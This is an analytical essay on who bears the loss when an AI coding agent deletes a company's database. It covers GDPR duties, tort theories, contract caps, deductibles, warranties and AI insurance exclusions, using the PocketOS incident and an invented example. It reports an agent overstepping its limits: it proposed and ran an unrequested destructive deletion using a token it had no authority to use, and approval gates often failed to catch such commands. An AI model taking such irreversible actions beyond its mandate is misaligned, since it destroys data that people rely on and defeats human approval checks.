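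Data protection law applies much more widely. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the accidental destruction or loss of personal data through a failure of security is a breach, even if no outsider sees the data. In the example, each rental business would usually be the controller, which decides why the data is processed, while the software firm and the host process it on the business's behalf. The firm must tell the businesses about the breach without undue delay. Each business then normally has 72 hours from learning of it, including weekends, to notify its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the period to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches.

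The GDPR also requires appropriate security, including the ability to restore personal data promptly after an incident and testing that the safeguards work. A firm that kept its only backups on the same volume as the database would struggle to show that it had complied. Regulators can fine a company up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching its security or notification duties.

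People who suffer damage because of a breach can claim compensation from the controller, or from the processor if the processor failed in its own duties. A company avoids liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event. This helps the renters at the counter, who have no contract with the software firm and little chance of winning a negligence claim. They still have to prove actual damage, and a lost booking record may have caused them only a morning of irritation.

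American data-breach laws often don't apply when an agent destroys records without showing them to anyone. State notification laws mostly concern people who obtain data without permission, and California's statutory damages for a breach require theft, disclosure or something similar.

### What scholars would change

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that existing tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, can handle AI agents with modest changes. He criticises "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that a new technology must need new law. In his view, AI agents mostly resemble other products, but they raise special difficulties when they are especially complex and opaque, or when much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for the system.

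One of his proposals is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which a producer is liable even if it was careful. This would suit a medical system trained on too few scans of a rare disease. It is harder to apply to the software firm's loss, because it would be hard to identify which missing examples made the agent use the wrong token. The token's excessive permissions would also have been dangerous with a better-trained model.

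His comparison with medical malpractice is more useful. Doctors often can't say whether a patient would have recovered with proper treatment, but courts have found ways to decide such cases. Some American states compensate the patient for a lost chance of recovery. If a court applied that idea to a missing approval gate that would have caught 13.6 per cent of such errors, it would award $27,200 of the $200,000 loss instead of nothing. Courts have mostly confined the idea to medicine, so this would extend the law, though it wouldn't create a new system of liability.

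Herbosch discusses other scholars who want larger changes. Renee Henson would extend strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to AI, and Alicia Lai has proposed giving AI systems legal personhood. Strict liability would spare the 50 businesses from proving that the firm was careless, but the businesses might still recover nothing for missed bookings unless lawmakers also changed the economic loss rule. Personhood would help only if the law also required someone to fund or insure the AI system, because otherwise it would have no money to pay a judgment.

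Gabison and Xian describe a long-running argument that AI companies should bear strict product liability because their systems are opaque. The argument rests partly on Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed's 1972 case for placing liability on whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. Gabison and Xian suggest that as agents become more autonomous, they resemble services more than products, and that negligence combined with a principal's liability for its agent may then suit them better. A principal could be liable for choosing an unsuitable agent, for supervising it badly, or for the agent's own wrongful act.

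These theories would lead to different defendants in the firm's case. Strict product liability favors suing Anysphere or Anthropic, while liability for one's agent favors suing the firm. The lowest-cost rule arguably favors suing Railway, which could have delayed the deletion for a few dollars. That argument is persuasive for a standard safeguard that protects every customer, but less so for the stray token, which the firm could have removed more cheaply than anyone else.

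Gabison and Xian also draw on Ronald Coase's argument that parties can allocate risk by contract once the law has made their rights clear. That works best between companies that can bargain. A small firm that clicks to accept a vendor's terms can't negotiate the cap, and the 50 businesses were never party to those terms. Herbosch distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI agent from people exposed to one without any influence over its use. The rental businesses are in between, because they chose the software firm but not its agent.

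Under present American rules, with contracts like those above, the loss would probably fall roughly as follows.

| Party | What it probably bears | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm (deployer) | Its own $50,000, plus its customers' claims up to any cap in its contracts | Proof of gross negligence by the host |
| The 50 business customers | Most of their $150,000 | A higher cap in their contract with the firm, or a court that treats lost data as damaged property |
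| People whose records were lost | Their own costs and inconvenience | A GDPR claim, if European law applies and they can prove damage |
| Agent vendor | Nothing, or at most a year's fees | A court that refuses to enforce the data-loss exclusion |
| Model vendor | Nothing, if the firm bought the model through the agent vendor | A successful product liability claim |
| Host | Nothing, or at most a year's fees | Proof of gross negligence |
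| Engineer | No damages, but perhaps dismissal | Deliberate misconduct |

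## Can insurance and warranties make someone take care?

A firm that faces $50,000 in losses of its own, plus claims from its customers, may want to insure against the risk. Insurance can keep the firm in business, but full cover leaves it little financial reason to prevent a deletion.

Insurers can restore some of the incentive to take care by offering partial cover or by checking how careful the customer is. According to Shavell's *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979), partial cover is usually best when the insurer can't observe care, because the customer still loses something in an accident. An insurer that can observe care accurately and cheaply can offer full cover and charge careless customers more.

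### How large a deductible has to be

A deductible is a fixed amount that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. In the invented example, one database change in 2,000 destroys $200,000 of data, and a $15 review stops 90 per cent of the harmful changes. Suppose the deployer is responsible for the whole loss and its policy pays everything above a deductible *D*. The deployer then gains from the gate only when

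*p* · *q* · *D* > *c*, so *D* > $15 × 2,000 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $33,300.

With a $10,000 deductible, a review saves the deployer only $4.50. The deductible must be at least one sixth of the loss for the gate to be worth its price, the same share that an uninsured deployer had to bear.

A co-payment gives a deployer a better reason to limit damage than a deductible does, because the deployer pays a percentage of every loss. The outside backup in the earlier example costs $4,240 a year and cuts the cost of an accident from $200,000 to $20,000. Without the backup, a deployer pays $20,000 after an accident under either a $20,000 deductible or a 10 per cent co-payment. With the backup, it still pays $20,000 under the deductible but only $2,000 under the co-payment. At twenty changes a week, the backup saves the deployer about $9,400 a year on average under the co-payment and nothing under the deductible.

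Premiums can encourage care even when insurance covers the full loss. At twenty changes a week, a good approval gate prevents $93,600 of expected loss a year, and the reviews cost $15,600. If the insurer could verify the gate, any annual discount between those two figures would leave both the insurer and the policyholder better off.

But the insurer also has to verify that the gate's reviewers catch harmful changes. If they stop only 13.6 per cent of them, as Anthropic's testers did, the gate prevents about $14,100 of loss a year. Any discount large enough to pay for the reviews would then lose the insurer money. An insurer could ask customers to mix harmless decoys into the approval requests and report how many the reviewers refused.

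An insurer can also make a safeguard a condition of cover and refuse to pay if it was missing. The insurer then doesn't have to inspect every customer in advance, but a customer who misread the condition may learn only after a loss that it isn't covered. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

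### Did cyber insurers' requirements reduce losses?

Cyber insurers began asking much more about multi-factor authentication and protected backups after ransomware claims rose around 2020. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Clients that used software to keep their systems on secure settings had far fewer incidents. Multi-factor authentication made a smaller difference, mainly where companies used it for all their sensitive systems.

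This is some evidence that the safeguards work, though companies that adopt one safeguard are probably careful in other ways too. It is weaker evidence that insurance makes companies take care, because it doesn't show that an insurer's demand led any of them to adopt the safeguard. A 2021 study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found that cyber insurance had done less to improve security than policymakers had hoped.

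AI incidents may also need different safeguards. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally claims standard cyber controls didn't help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. Her company wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, so it benefits if the claim is true. The claim also fits database deletions poorly, since restricted tokens and separate backups are standard controls, and either could have prevented most of the harm to PocketOS.

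### What insurers cover in late 2026

General liability insurance pays when others claim that a business injured them or damaged their property. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard wording for much of the American market, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. According to Carrier Management (2026), form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage from the cover for products and completed work. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes Verisk's definition of generative AI, which includes systems that create code and so would normally include a coding agent.

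These exclusions change little for a deleted database, because ISO's standard general liability policy has excluded most claims for lost data for about two decades. Errors and omissions insurance matters more, because it covers claims that a firm's service failed its clients. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* notes that a technology policy of this type might cover the failure of an AI-enabled service even if the policy doesn't mention AI. But the insurer W. R. Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion for errors and omissions policies, among others. The proposed wording, quoted in aicentral's *The coverage gap*, bars claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If the software firm's policy had that exclusion, the firm would probably have to pay the 50 businesses' claims itself.

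It is unclear how many policies contain such wording. Phillips (2026) writes in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, but not all of them use them. AIG told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. In July, the Verisk vice president who helped write the standard forms didn't know how many insurers had adopted them.

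In principle, an exclusion restores the incentive to take care because the deployer bears the loss again, but only if the deployer knows about the exclusion. A company that wrongly thinks it is covered will take as little care as an insured company but bear the loss itself. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

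Insurance depends on most customers not having losses at the same time, which gives insurers a reason for caution about AI even when customers are careful. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but he worries that a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

A company can't count on cyber insurance, the most natural source of cover, when its own agent destroys its data. Most cyber policies are written for a security event such as a break-in, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, but an agent can cause a loss using access the company gave it. Some insurers may class an agent's costly decision as a non-cyber event, but QBE says its policies still apply if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

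Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) uses PocketOS as an example of a loss that insurance might not cover at all, because the agent had valid credentials and there was no intruder. A company in that position could argue that the loss involved human error, which Phillips says typical cyber policies cover, because a person had left the token in a file. It could also argue that the agent had no authority to use that token. The result would depend on the policy's wording, and no leading court case has settled how to read the new AI clauses.

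Even a policy that covers a claim may pay less than its headline limit. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. Liability insurance also pays only what the insured firm legally owes. If the software firm's contract caps each rental business's claim at $1,200, the firm's insurer won't pay a business more than that. The businesses would need their own cover for a supplier's failure.

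### Does any AI policy require a gate or a backup?

Several insurers now sell policies written for AI, but public accounts of them don't mention approval gates or backups as conditions of cover. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that the specialist insurer Armilla tests a customer's models and checks its risk management against international standards. Munich Re covers companies that design models and companies that use them. Either insurer may ask about gates or backups privately, or require them in individual contracts.

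Cowbell plans to sell a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from 1 January 2027. It covers agents that exceed their authority or "act without required approval", according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The quoted wording seems to apply only if somebody had required approval. A company that never required it might have to show instead that the agent exceeded its authority, which is harder if nobody wrote down what the agent was allowed to do.

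The most detailed public requirements come from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, reproduces the standard's 15 July 2026 release. Under that release, a company should restrict its agents to approved tools, limit how often they can act, and log what they do. Human approval of sensitive operations is optional, listed as something a company "may" do. The standard also calls for limits on agents' access and safe storage of credentials, but has no control for backups.

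Reviewers miss many dangerous commands, so making human approval optional is defensible. Leaving out backups is harder to defend because, in the invented example, a tested external backup prevents about as much loss as a good reviewer at roughly a quarter of the price.

In February 2026 the voice-software company ElevenLabs became the first to have an active insurance policy based on AIUC's certificate, after more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). That policy covers a vendor's voice agents, but an insurer can learn little from a vendor's certificate about a deployer's token files. AIUC says that certifying a provider doesn't show that a particular use is properly set up.

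AIUC has an incentive to certify strictly if it loses money when certified agents fail. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's business, some of it contingent, and doesn't carry the full risk. Contingent commission usually depends on how profitable the policies are, so AIUC may still lose money on bad certificates, but less than the insurer does.

### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply?

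If insurers can't yet tell careful deployers from careless ones, it matters more how the law and contracts initially assign the loss. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should aim to reduce the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, meaning the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. That party can then compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent, and take the precaution if it costs less. In the PocketOS case, different parties were best placed to prevent different failures.

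| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it most cheaply | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The API deleted the volume at once | Railway | The 48-hour delay already in use on its website |
| The token worked across the whole account, with no clear warning | Railway | A display of each token's permissions when a customer creates it |
| The agent could read the token | PocketOS | A storage place that the agent can't reach |
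| The newest reachable backup was three months old | PocketOS, with Railway responsible for keeping backups on the same volume | A regular copy with another company |
| The coding tool ran the deletion | Anysphere, unless PocketOS had switched approval requests off | A hold on destructive requests |
| The model proposed a deletion that nobody had asked for | Anthropic | Further training, at an unknown cost |
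| Rental businesses had no list of Saturday's customers | The rental businesses, if they had known of the risk | A printout on Friday afternoon |

Some precautions in the table are not worth buying once others are in place. If Railway delays deletions, for example, the $15 human review costs more than it saves. The delay also protects all of Railway's customers at once, which makes Railway the best candidate to bear the loss from an instant deletion.

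Calabresi's principle is harder to apply to the model. Anthropic can reduce unwanted deletions for many deployers at once, but it can't see which database a customer values or whether a backup exists. Judges would also struggle to estimate what better training would have cost. And if a court makes one party pay for the whole loss, the others have less reason to take even easy precautions.

### Why a full warranty can backfire

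Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross analysed this problem in 1985 in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*. A seller chooses how well to make a product and a buyer chooses how carefully to use it, but neither can fully observe the other's choice. A complete warranty gives the seller a strong reason to build a reliable product, but leaves the buyer with little reason to look after it. With no warranty, the buyer has a strong reason to take care, but the seller has little reason to make the product reliable. Sellers therefore often do best with a partial warranty, even though it leaves both sides less careful than ideal.

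The same thing happens if a vendor promises to cover its customers' losses from every deletion. Suppose the expected loss is $100 per change, and that safe defaults from the vendor and careful handling of tokens and backups by the customer would each halve it. Each precaution costs $10 per change. Taking both would reduce the expected loss to $25, for a total cost of $45, compared with $60 if only one is taken.

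The total cost is $60 if the vendor pays for every loss, because the customer then stops guarding its tokens, and also $60 if the vendor pays for none, because the vendor then drops its safe defaults. When one side is already careful, a precaution by the other reduces the loss by $25, so each side will spend $10 on its own precaution only if it bears more than 40 per cent of the loss. An even split meets this condition for both. If each precaution cost $15, each side would need to bear more than 60 per cent, which is impossible, even though using both precautions would still be cheapest overall.

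The vendors' contracts, with their low caps on liability, put them much closer to paying for nothing.

A warranty with conditions could work better than simply splitting the loss, because some precautions are easy to check afterwards. Railway could promise to pay if a customer deletes a volume and Railway can't restore it within 48 hours. The warranty could exclude customers who chose to skip the deletion delay, and cover only the loss that a weekly outside backup would not have prevented. This would give Railway a reason to maintain the delay while still leaving customers a reason to keep a copy elsewhere.

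### Firms too small to pay

Shavell's 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem* explains why liability works badly against firms that can't pay for the harm they cause. Such firms take too little care, take on too many risky activities, and have little reason to buy liability insurance. For the small company with $20,000 in assets from the earlier example, full cover at a fair price would cost $100 per change, while its own exposure without insurance is only $10 per change.

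Huberman, Mayers and Smith (1983), in *Optimal Insurance Policy Indemnity Schedules*, use similar reasoning to explain why policies have upper limits. Bankruptcy already protects a firm from losses beyond its assets, so it has little reason to buy coverage above that level.

A large deductible doesn't solve the problem either. The deployer in the example will pay for human review only if its deductible is above $33,300, and it doesn't have that much money. To make the deployer take care, either the insurer has to check its safeguards or the loss has to fall on a company that can pay.

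### Strict liability, shared liability or compulsory cover?

Under strict liability, a host or vendor would owe compensation for a deletion even if nobody could prove it was careless. This suits precautions that outsiders can't see, such as how thoroughly a vendor tests its guardrails. A host also learns about accidents across all its customers, while a single deployer may go years without one. But strict liability without any defence works like a full warranty. Careful customers would pay higher prices to cover careless ones, and some hosts might stop letting agents use their APIs. Lawmakers could reduce these problems by letting a host pay less when the customer had left a powerful token exposed or kept no outside copy of the data.

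Shared liability gives everyone some reason to be careful, but in the earlier example a quarter of the loss was too little to make any of the four companies pay for a worthwhile precaution. Courts could instead divide the loss only among the companies that skipped a reasonable precaution. A host that expected the other three to be careful would then have a strong reason to build the delay, because it would bear the whole loss if it didn't. Courts can apply this rule more easily to a missing delay than to an engineer who approved a prompt without reading it. Lawsuits also cost too much for most businesses that have lost $3,000, which weakens any rule that relies on them to sue.

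Compulsory insurance would provide money to pay claims against small firms and give insurers a reason to inspect those firms. But it could also make firms less careful. Without insurance, the firm with $20,000 in assets would save $8.90 per change by using a machine reviewer that costs 25 cents, so it would use one. If the law made it buy full cover from an insurer that couldn't observe its safeguards, the reviewer would save it nothing, and it might switch the reviewer off. Reuters reports that insurers have little history of AI claims to learn from, so many would probably have to guess which safeguards to demand.

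The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published Allen's (2026) *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, which recommends four policy interventions to build an American market in AI insurance. Allen wants insurance to speed up the adoption of AI. Faster adoption would have drawbacks as well as benefits if insurers covered deployers before learning how to check the deployers' backups.

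For a loss like PocketOS's, strict liability makes most sense for a host that destroys data instantly on a single request, unless the customer knowingly chose to skip a delay. The host can pay more easily than a small deployer, and delaying deletion is cheap and easy to verify. The case for compulsory insurance is weaker for now, but it would be stronger if insurers could test whether a backup restores, because a firm can fake a careful reviewer much more easily than a working copy of its database.
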